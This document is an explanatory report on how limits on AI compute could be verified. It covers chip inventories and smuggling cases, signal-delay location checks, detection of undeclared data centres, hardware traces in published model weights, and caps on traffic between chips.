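# Verifying limits on AI compute: methods, existing institutions and the protection of secrets

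## What is a compute limit, and what does it mean to verify one?

A compute limit is a rule that caps, bans or sets conditions on the use of computing power (compute) for artificial intelligence. Specialised chips do this computing when a company trains an AI model, which means creating or changing it by passing data through it. They also do it when the company runs the finished model to produce output, which engineers call inference. The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Large training runs use so many that regulators have set thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Verifying a limit means finding out whether the company or state that accepted it is keeping to it.

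The idea of verifying compute limits by monitoring chips goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce domestic rules on large training runs and check each other's compliance with a future agreement. He proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model in their memory, that developers keep records that explain the snapshots, and that someone monitor the chip supply chain so that no one could stockpile untracked hardware. Much of the later work refines one of these three parts.

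### Why the rules aim at chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, and a rule could in principle restrict any of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard case for choosing compute. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that a seller can refuse to deliver and an inspector can count. A large training run also needs thousands of them in one cluster with a large power supply, which gives outsiders something to detect.

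Advanced AI chips also come from only a few firms. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, and the factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A verifier counting new chips therefore has few places to watch.

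Research has no such bottleneck. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent expresses any mix of AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance.) Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He adds that the gap is narrower than it looks, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a researcher who wants to confirm one eventually needs a lot of hardware. Limits on compute therefore constrain research mainly in its late stages and hardly at all at the start, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute that a given result needs.

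Sastry and colleagues also write that compute "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That seems right for the number of chips, but too optimistic for how the chips have been used. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways to show that a known data centre is not running a large training job, and judged the task difficult overall against a determined state.

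### Four kinds of limit

"Compute limit" covers rules that look alike on paper and ask quite different things of a verifier.

The most familiar compute limit is a cap on a single training run, such as a rule that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. To verify compliance, the verifier must establish that no collection of chips under a company's control, in one building or spread over several, carried out a run above the cap. Measuring only the runs that the company reports is not enough. Scher and Thiergart describe the usual approach, which they call compute accounting. The inspected party keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests whether the entries are true, and the two then work out whether the unexplained hours would have been enough for a violation. If not, the party has complied, whatever it did with those hours.

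A cap on total chips needs no register. It limits how much hardware a company or a state may hold, so the verifier has to count the chips and establish that none are missing from the count, but doesn't need to know what they compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The cap's coverage matters as much as its level, since Epoch AI also found in a May 2026 analysis that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A cap on the leading developers alone would leave most of the world's AI chips with other owners, some of whom rent chips out. The cap also doesn't distinguish between research and serving customers, so a company that has reached it must choose between the two.

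The third rule, which drew the most attention in the autumn of 2026, limits the share of a company's compute that may go to AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a developer that cuts capabilities research, meaning research that makes models more able, from 66% of its compute to 20%, with 51% then going to customers. Under a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, policy would push resources out of automated AI research and into applications or safety work only if that research crossed a danger threshold.

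Here the verifier has to establish a fraction, which requires the company's total compute and a correct label for every large job. An honest company and an auditor could disagree about the labels. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so research and customer work don't have separate chips. Tom's Hardware reported this from the company's stock-market filing in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that the rest, at least 66% of the bill, went to training, research and the company's internal use of Claude combined. A rule about capabilities research would have to separate these uses.

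Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction short of switching the chips off needs some check of this kind, because the obvious way around a rule is to do what it forbids on compute that nobody monitors effectively. On this view, even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally, fails without a trustworthy account of where all the compute went. The argument is persuasive for large violations, but less so for research that fits on a handful of chips, for the reason Scher gives.

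The last rule is a duty to declare, under which a developer may train whatever it likes but must report any run above a threshold. In the version that the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines, the developer notifies its government or an international body before training starts, and the firm that supplies the computing power checks for the notice before granting access. This is the mildest of the four rules and probably the easiest to get companies to accept, but it is not much easier to verify than a ban. The verifier must establish that the declared figures are true and, as with a cap on single runs, that no undeclared run exceeded the threshold. Regulators have mostly skipped this problem so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves,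 with no independent technical check.

### How to estimate the size of a run

Two formulas do most of the work. One starts from the model:

> training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

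The other starts from the hardware:

> training FLOP ≈ number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (roughly an H100 working with 16-bit numbers), performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. It would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and about four hours to finish a run of Chinchilla's size. A fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's figure for OpenAI in 2025, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days if the company could put all of it on one job at the same utilisation.

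Developers know the inputs to the parameter formula before they start, so they can estimate a run's training compute in advance. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this among the reasons that training compute is a good regulatory target, along with a regulator's ability to verify it afterwards. But developers keep those inputs secret. An outsider might be able to observe the inputs to the hardware formula, and a verifier who has both estimates can compare them. Suppose a company declares a model whose parameters and tokens imply 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips were busy long enough to perform 10²⁶. Half of the work then needs another explanation, which may be innocent.

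Utilisation is the most uncertain number in this estimate. A verifier who cannot measure it can assume 100% and get a ceiling of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the 100,000 chips over those 29 days. The ceiling holds only for a stated number format, because an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. An agreement that set a FLOP threshold without specifying the format would leave a loophole of a factor of two.

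### Why a cap on one run is a weaker proxy than it was

In 2023, the size of a model's largest training run was a reasonable proxy for how capable, and perhaps how dangerous, the model would be. At the time, developers put most of a model's training compute into pre-training, one long pass over a huge body of text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, published in March 2026, still calls training compute a useful, though imperfect, proxy because the most capable systems tend to be those trained with the most compute. Two changes have made the proxy less reliable.

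The growth of reinforcement learning complicates limits on training compute. After pre-training, the developer has the model attempt a great many problems, scores the attempts automatically and adjusts the model towards whatever worked. Most of the compute can go into generating the attempts, which is inference. The parameter formula misses much of this compute because it doesn't count discarded attempts as training tokens. A company could also stop pre-training just under a cap and then improve the model through a series of later runs, each under the cap, unless the rule adds up all the compute that went into one model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists fine-tuning among the possible ways round a threshold, along with distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Drafters have started to respond, and one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and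 Barten compare sets a separate limit for training after the main run.

The other change is heavier use of inference itself. A model that spends more computation on a question often answers it better, and a cap on training does not cover that computation. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that agreements might one day have to cover inference and post-training as well as pre-training. The MIRI summary notes that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so a verifier would need more than the hardware to test a claim that chips are used only for inference.

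Epoch AI looked at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs made up a small share of each company's spending on research compute. The rest went to work such as experiments. Three companies are a small sample, and spending is an imperfect measure of computation. Epoch notes that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations is somewhat larger than their share of spending. Even so, a company could respect a cap on its largest run and carry on with most of its research, which largely explains why the proposals of late 2026 are framed in terms of shares of compute.

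### Verification and enforcement

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, use "verify" to mean that nations could detect non-compliance, ideally early and with high reliability. They leave enforcement, the response to a violation, to later work. Verification and enforcement are easy to confuse with AI chips because one device can do both. A chip that reports how long it ran supports verification. If the chip must also stop working unless an authority renews its licence, whoever issues the licence can shut it down. A government might well let a rival monitor its chips but refuse to let that rival disable them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, urge caution with mechanisms that double as enforcement tools and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of them.

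Verifying that a limit was followed also doesn't establish that the limit was a good one. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cap on operations. Even if a verifier proved that a model stayed under the cap, somebody would still have to show that models under it are acceptably safe.

The basic terms come from arms control. A declaration is a formal statement by the inspected party of what it holds and does. An inspection is a visit, or other direct access, by which the verifier tests the declaration. It requires the inspected party's consent, given case by case or in advance by treaty. National technical means are the satellites, sensors and intelligence services that a state uses without the other side's help. Scher notes that treaties from SALT I (1972) to New START (2010) expressly authorised them and forbade each party to interfere with the other's. For AI, Wasil and colleagues count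 satellite and infrared images, power consumption, customs records and financial intelligence as national technical means. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into checking that the declared uses of compute are what the party claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses, either inside known data centres or on chips that the party has hidden.

### Who is checking whom

How good the evidence must be depends on the relation between the two sides, and the literature deals with three.

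A regulator checking a company has the legal power to demand documents, question staff under oath and punish false statements. The MIRI summary observes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law, so some tools designed for treaties would be excessive. The more likely problem is that a company will describe its workloads in whatever way suits it.

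Companies that check one another under a voluntary pact to slow down together have no such powers, and as competitors they cannot show each other their records. Proposals for this setting therefore rely on an intermediary. Lifland wants third-party auditors, ideally with government support. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports how the company divides its compute and announces a plan to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures.

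Verification between rival states is the hardest case, and most of the technical literature is written with it in mind. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying, and says that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on it. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to picture the United States and China checking a bilateral deal. A state can build a secret facility, tamper with chips, or order a company to keep false records. It will also suspect the equipment the other side brings in, which is why the UN Scientific Advisory Board says that several countries would have to audit any monitoring hardware for hidden back doors. A regulator can often work with a company's signed log because it can prosecute the person who signed it. A foreign government lacks that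 power, so it will want evidence that the company's own government could not have forged.

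## How can a verifier know where the chips are?

Because so few factories make advanced AI chips, Scher and Thiergart advise verifiers to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to find, and several small ones can increasingly train a model together. The verifier would establish where every chip is on a starting date, then make sure not to lose track of any afterwards.

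### From the factory to the scrapyard

An inventory begins with production records of how many working chips left the factory, their serial numbers and which customers they were for. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how firms used to track sensitive products. Employees watched the production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This method is expensive, open to abuse and hard to use for millions of chips.

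The customer's name is the weakest part of the factory record, because a factory can report its output correctly and still be wrong about who ordered it. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire explains that a US rule of November 2026 closes loopholes through which Chinese companies had AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. The US had already closed the TSMC route once before.

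The next step is a registry that lists each chip's serial number, owner and site. The United States has only parts of one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the licence applications and export filings held by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, show cumulative shipments but not which chips are at each site today. Only one class of foreign buyer, Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

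A registry goes out of date at the first unreported resale. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders or from the many small resellers that a few large distributors supply. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. An auditor could then pick chips at random and trace them through contracts, bills of lading and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such document checks as low, because a smuggler can forge documents or hide behind shell companies. US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices into shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

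Inspectors eventually have to visit the site and compare the serial numbers in the racks with the registry, normally for a random sample of chips. If 1% of the chips on the list are missing or fake, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But that calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a fake. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the allegations, the men filled the racks with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read labels would have passed that site. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment works, look for tampered stickers and compare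 people's credentials with a list submitted in advance.

Chips can also be moved after an accurate count. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that smugglers had chips installed in data centres in permitted countries, let them pass inspection, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras to cover the time between visits. Numbered seals on racks would serve a similar purpose, since the next inspector could recount the racks with broken seals. But data centre staff constantly replace failed parts, so they would have to log each time they opened a rack, and inspectors would have to check the log too.

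The last entry in a chip's record is its retirement. If the registry removes a chip solely because its owner reports it scrapped, a false report is the easiest way to move a working chip into a hidden cluster. The verifier would have to collect the chip or watch it being destroyed.

### A balance for one country

Nuclear inspectors face the same bookkeeping problem with uranium and plutonium. For each site and period they take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and other removals, and compare the result with a physical count. They call any difference "material unaccounted for". The same sum works for chips. Suppose an agreement covers a country that held 400,000 AI chips at the last count:

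| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400,000 |
| Plus imports | 140,000 |
| Plus domestic production | 10,000 |
| Minus exports | 30,000 |
| Minus chips destroyed in front of inspectors | 20,000 |
| **Expected stock** | **500,000** |
| Counted stock | 488,000 |
| **Gap** | **12,000** |

The gap is 2.4% of the expected stock, and by itself it doesn't prove anything. The inspectors compare serial numbers and find that 7,000 of the missing chips were in customs warehouses on the day of the count. Another 3,000 had gone back to the manufacturer for repair, and the manufacturer confirms receiving them. That leaves 2,000 chips unaccounted for. If they are scattered over hundreds of owners, poor record-keeping is a plausible cause. If all of them went through one reseller to a firm that has since closed, the verifier has a case to investigate. The amount is not trivial, since 2,000 H100s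 at 40% utilisation could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because they are separate objects with serial numbers. If the records are honest, a count should match them exactly, and if chips are missing, the verifier knows which ones. A plant that processes uranium as powder or liquid has to measure it, and because of measurement error the records almost never match exactly, so inspectors must decide whether a discrepancy is larger than the error. However, an inspector can confirm uranium by its radiation, but can't tell a convincing dummy server from a real one without switching it on.

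A single country's balance also can't reveal undeclared imports. If smugglers bring in 50,000 chips and nobody declares them, the chips are missing from both the recorded imports and the count, so the balance still closes. The gap appears in the balance of the country the chips left. A national balance is therefore only as reliable as the balances of the country's trading partners. For chips made domestically, the verifier needs access to the factories.

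### How large is the gap today?

The trade in smuggled chips shows roughly how much hardware can go missing without such a system. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which it equates to the compute of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) quotes a range from Epoch AI of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, potentially a third of China's computing capacity. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one of the newest chips counts as more than one H100-equivalent. *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* (UA.News), which relays a TechCrunch report, attributes a figure of about 2 million chips to Epoch. That figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's range and may count something broader.

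The estimates vary this widely because researchers see only the schemes that have been uncovered. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University told Tavenner that indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten. These give only a minimum for the total. If half of the smuggling is hidden, the true volume is twice the visible one, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as large. The Vanguard's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who said that the diversion in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent", but that figure excludes any smuggling that never reached a court.

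Forecasters have also underestimated the scale of smuggling. CNAS (2023) expected that China-linked buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of about 140,000 for 2024 alone.

Import figures can help a verifier decide where to count chips first. McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia all ranked among the top eight importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. These imports don't prove that chips are being smuggled to China, because many may be in local data centres that Chinese customers use remotely. ChinaTalk estimates that such rented computing supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. An inspector in Malaysia can tell a rented chip from a smuggled one by checking whether it is still in the country.

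### What signal delay can prove

Visits are slow, so researchers have looked for ways to check a chip's location remotely. The leading method uses a signal's travel time. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, a simple form of attestation, and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply takes to arrive.

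No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go out and back, the distance to the chip obeys

> distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

or 150 km for each millisecond. In optical fibre, light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which brings the realistic figure down to about 100 km. Suppose a chip in the Malaysian state of Johor answers a landmark in Singapore within 2 milliseconds. It is then at most 300 km away. Mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Singapore, so no chip there could have answered in under 10 milliseconds.

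The response time gives only a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark. Busy networks, indirect cables and deliberate delay can make an answer arrive later, but nobody can make it arrive sooner than physics allows. An answer after 20 milliseconds puts the chip somewhere within 3,000 km, a range that includes both Johor and southern China, so it can't show which of the two the chip is in. A verifier therefore needs landmarks close to where the chips are supposed to be.

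With several landmarks, the verifier can estimate a chip's position as well as its maximum distance from each landmark. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method by Kohls and Diaz that searches for the location that best fits all the measured distances. A memo, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, puts the median error in this line of work at under 100 km, which is good enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai but not to settle a case near a border. The estimated position is also easier to manipulate than the maximum distances, because an operator can shift it by delaying some answers, although this cannot make the chip appear closer to a landmark than it is.

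The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares signal delay with GPS. Delay is much less precise but harder to fake. The institute estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia has since built one. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as software that customers install themselves. It uses the security functions of recent chips and the signal delay to Nvidia's servers.

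A fast answer proves only that the key is nearby, not that the chip is. If someone extracts the key from a chip in Shanghai, a computer in Singapore can use it to answer for that chip. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

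Even an untampered chip reveals little besides its location. It cannot respond to a location check while it sits in a crate or warehouse, and a chip without the software never responds. Location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving a US company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection to treating location checks as a complete export control, but it matters less for an inventory, because what the chip computes is a separate question.

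### Comparing the methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most systematic comparison so far of ways to verify where chips are. In his interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise says they judged five kinds of method on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical visits, inspections of chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation (including GPS and signal delay). Only physical visits and signal delay met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

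The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare each method's cost with the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious readings. He says location checks generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

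Avellar and Grunewald also rate both visits and signal delay highly, but they disagree with CSET about mail. They give a high rating to random return requests, in which an owner must send in a chip at short notice. CSET judged that a similar method, mail-in inspections, failed on security. CSET seems to be right about large diversions, because an owner could keep a few genuine chips ready to send. Requesting specific serial numbers at short notice would make that harder.

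CSET's result concerns smugglers and shouldn't be applied unchanged to a treaty, because a state with its own chip laboratories might be able to extract keys from thousands of chips, which a criminal network probably can't do. If it could, visits would be more useful than the simulations suggest.

### The Chip Security Act and China's objections

In the United States, location checks are close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*), a week after the Super Micro indictment. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).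 In early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to put it in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet passed that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

How much the law would help a verifier depends on what the Commerce Department accepts. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version of the text, allowed signal-delay checks, periodic on-site audits, or a certificate from a US-headquartered company that it still controls its chips, which is only the owner's word. Nvidia's industry group used to argue that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, but Eastland reports that Nvidia is now moving ahead of the law and will require "neocloud" customers abroad (firms that rent out AI chips) to use software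 that can track chips for US government audits.

Chinese officials see the same features as a threat. TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location functions could be back doors into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues more broadly that location checks would give US regulators access to the position and operating status of servers in Europe and Asia, and that American inspections of foreign data centres would infringe the host country's sovereignty and data security.

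Supporters of the bill have an answer to part of this. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. That deals with remote shutdown, but under an American law the United States would still learn where other countries keep their chips without disclosing where it keeps its own. A treaty could make the arrangement mutual, with both sides running the landmark servers and the answers revealing only a chip's general region. It would also have to cover Chinese-designed chips, which an American export law does not reach.

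### Sites that nobody declared

Some chips will escape any inventory, so a verifier also has to look for the buildings that house them. A data centre's power supply is the hardest thing to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly double that counting its share of the server, the network and the cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, and nearly all of that power leaves the building as heat. Satellite images can show the substation, the power lines and the rows of cooling units, and an infrared image can show the warm exhaust. Neither shows what is producing the heat, so an analyst has to rule out other explanations. A state could make detection harder by placing its chips beside a smelter or underground.

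Smaller sites are much harder to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that if an agreement bans large training runs, cheats will probably spread those runs over many sites, and they consider sites with about 5,000 chips worth monitoring. Such a site needs around 7 megawatts, which is an ordinary load for a factory. Twenty of them hold as many chips as the large site, but there is no single large target for a satellite to spot.

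A hidden data centre needs transformers, cooling machinery, backup generators and builders, so a verifier who can see suppliers' order books could narrow the search by looking for deliveries that match no declared site. Existing investigations have worked from published documents. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, lists a contract in which a Chinese state institute bought four Nvidia A100s, a chip under export restrictions since 2022. C4ADS traced only 56 chips through such purchases between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Reuters examined more than 150 tenders, investment plans, construction contracts and company documents and found projects linked to restricted Nvidia chips worth over 23 billion yuan, about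 $3.2 billion, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.

Careless operators reveal more by leaving their monitoring software readable online without a password. In October 2026 the security firm Lava searched the internet for such software. The Vanguard reports that Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips at addresses that appeared to be in China, including 374 of the restricted Blackwell generation. Lava cautioned that traffic can pass through China when the hardware is elsewhere.

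These finds depend on buyers who publish tenders and operators who forget to set passwords. A government that built a secret site in breach of a treaty would presumably do neither, so the other side would need informants or intelligence. Information from such sources can be specific but is hard to check. Before DeepSeek released a model reportedly trained on Blackwell chips, a senior US official told Reuters that the chips were believed to be in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The official would not say how the company had obtained them.

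### Hardware traces in published models

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group Unemployment Labs, claimed that it is possible to tell from a finished model what kind of chip its developer used. Before training, software fills the model's weights with random-looking starting values. A number called the seed determines the sequence of values, and the software divides the work of writing them among the chip's processing units. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives a simplified example. With 48 workers, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 it fills 1, 41 and 81. The pattern therefore depends on the number of workers, which differs between chip types. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 processing units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

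Training changes most of these values, but weights for symbols that never occur in the training data keep their starting values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for one that reproduced them. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an actual Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly. A Hopper H100 could not reproduce them, but it reproduced the surviving values of the older DeepSeek-V3. Altogether, he found Blackwell patterns in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Fakti reports that DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and that the result matched the disclosure every time.

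That is good evidence that the method can identify a chip type, but independent confirmation is weaker. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, includes DePue's claim that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he does not name them. DePue published his code, although the public collection initially lacked data for two of the six models. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. AMD chips in an unusual configuration could also have produced five of the six patterns. DePue's group considers that very unlikely, and ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

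Even a correct match shows only which chip wrote the starting values. The group's report, quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), states that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke export controls. The developers could have rented the chips abroad, and Tom's Hardware believes this was legal at the time (*Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*). The group also estimated how many chips the developers used, but has little confidence in those numbers.

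A verifier would find the method most useful for checking a declaration. If a country declares no Blackwell chips and one of its companies publishes a model with a Blackwell pattern, the company should be able to produce a rental contract for the chips. But the method works only on models with public weights, and now that DePue has explained it, a developer can easily defeat it by generating the starting values on an older chip or overwriting the unused rows. The official who spoke to Reuters about the Inner Mongolia site already expected DeepSeek to remove such traces before release.

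## How can a verifier tell what the declared chips are doing?

An inventory shows where the chips are, but the same H100 can train a model, serve customers and run a research experiment within a day, and the rack looks the same throughout. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that someone standing beside a computer without special tools can learn almost nothing about what it is computing.

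Researchers have proposed tools that restrict or record the data moving between chips, measure power use, or save what is in the chips' memory. The most informative tools repeat a sample of the work to see whether it gives the recorded result. Most testing so far concerns the claim that a group of chips only runs inference. A developer under a cap on training would make this claim about every chip that serves its customers.

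### Limits on traffic between chips

When many chips train one model, each uses its share of the data to calculate how the weights should change. The chips then have to pool these changes, called gradients, before the next step. In inference, the chips that hold one copy of the model also exchange a lot of data with each other, but the group only receives questions and sends back text. A verifier can therefore hinder training across groups while still allowing inference by restricting only the connections that lead out of each group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside connection that can carry text but not gradients.

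*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal forum post, quantifies the difference. The fast cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes per second. The post estimates that in late 2025 Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. A rack of 100 H100-equivalents would therefore process about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, per second. The author suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes per second in each direction. A 10-gigabyte set of gradients crosses the fast cable in a fortieth of a second. At the suggested limit, this would take 28 hours, and a training run has to repeat the exchange thousands of times.

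That ceiling may be too low. Google's average includes chips that were training or idle, so a rack that only serves users would carry more than 20 kilobytes per second. A rack that handles images or video would need far more.

The equipment is simple. Inspectors could replace the fast cables with slow ones or fit each cable with a device that caps the rate, and the post's author thinks a year's preparation would be enough for either. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors would need physical access and continuous monitoring, but not access to code. The company mainly loses flexibility, because it can no longer switch those chips to training when its customers are asleep. A company like Anthropic would have to divide its shared pool of chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for such limits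 and for caps on how fast the chips may operate.

Limits on communication slow reinforcement learning less than pre-training, because much of reinforcement learning is inference. A compute limit therefore shouldn't exempt chips just because their connections are slow. Inference that feeds training has to count as training, and the verifier has to check what the chips generated as well as how much data they exchanged.

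### Recording the traffic

A verifier who wants to know what the chips generated can tap the cables and record the data. Because the data include customers' messages and business secrets, the verifier usually gets only a hash, a short string that software calculates from the data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. The company keeps the data, and if the verifier later asks to see a particular record, the company can't substitute another one, because the substitute's hash wouldn't match the one the verifier kept.

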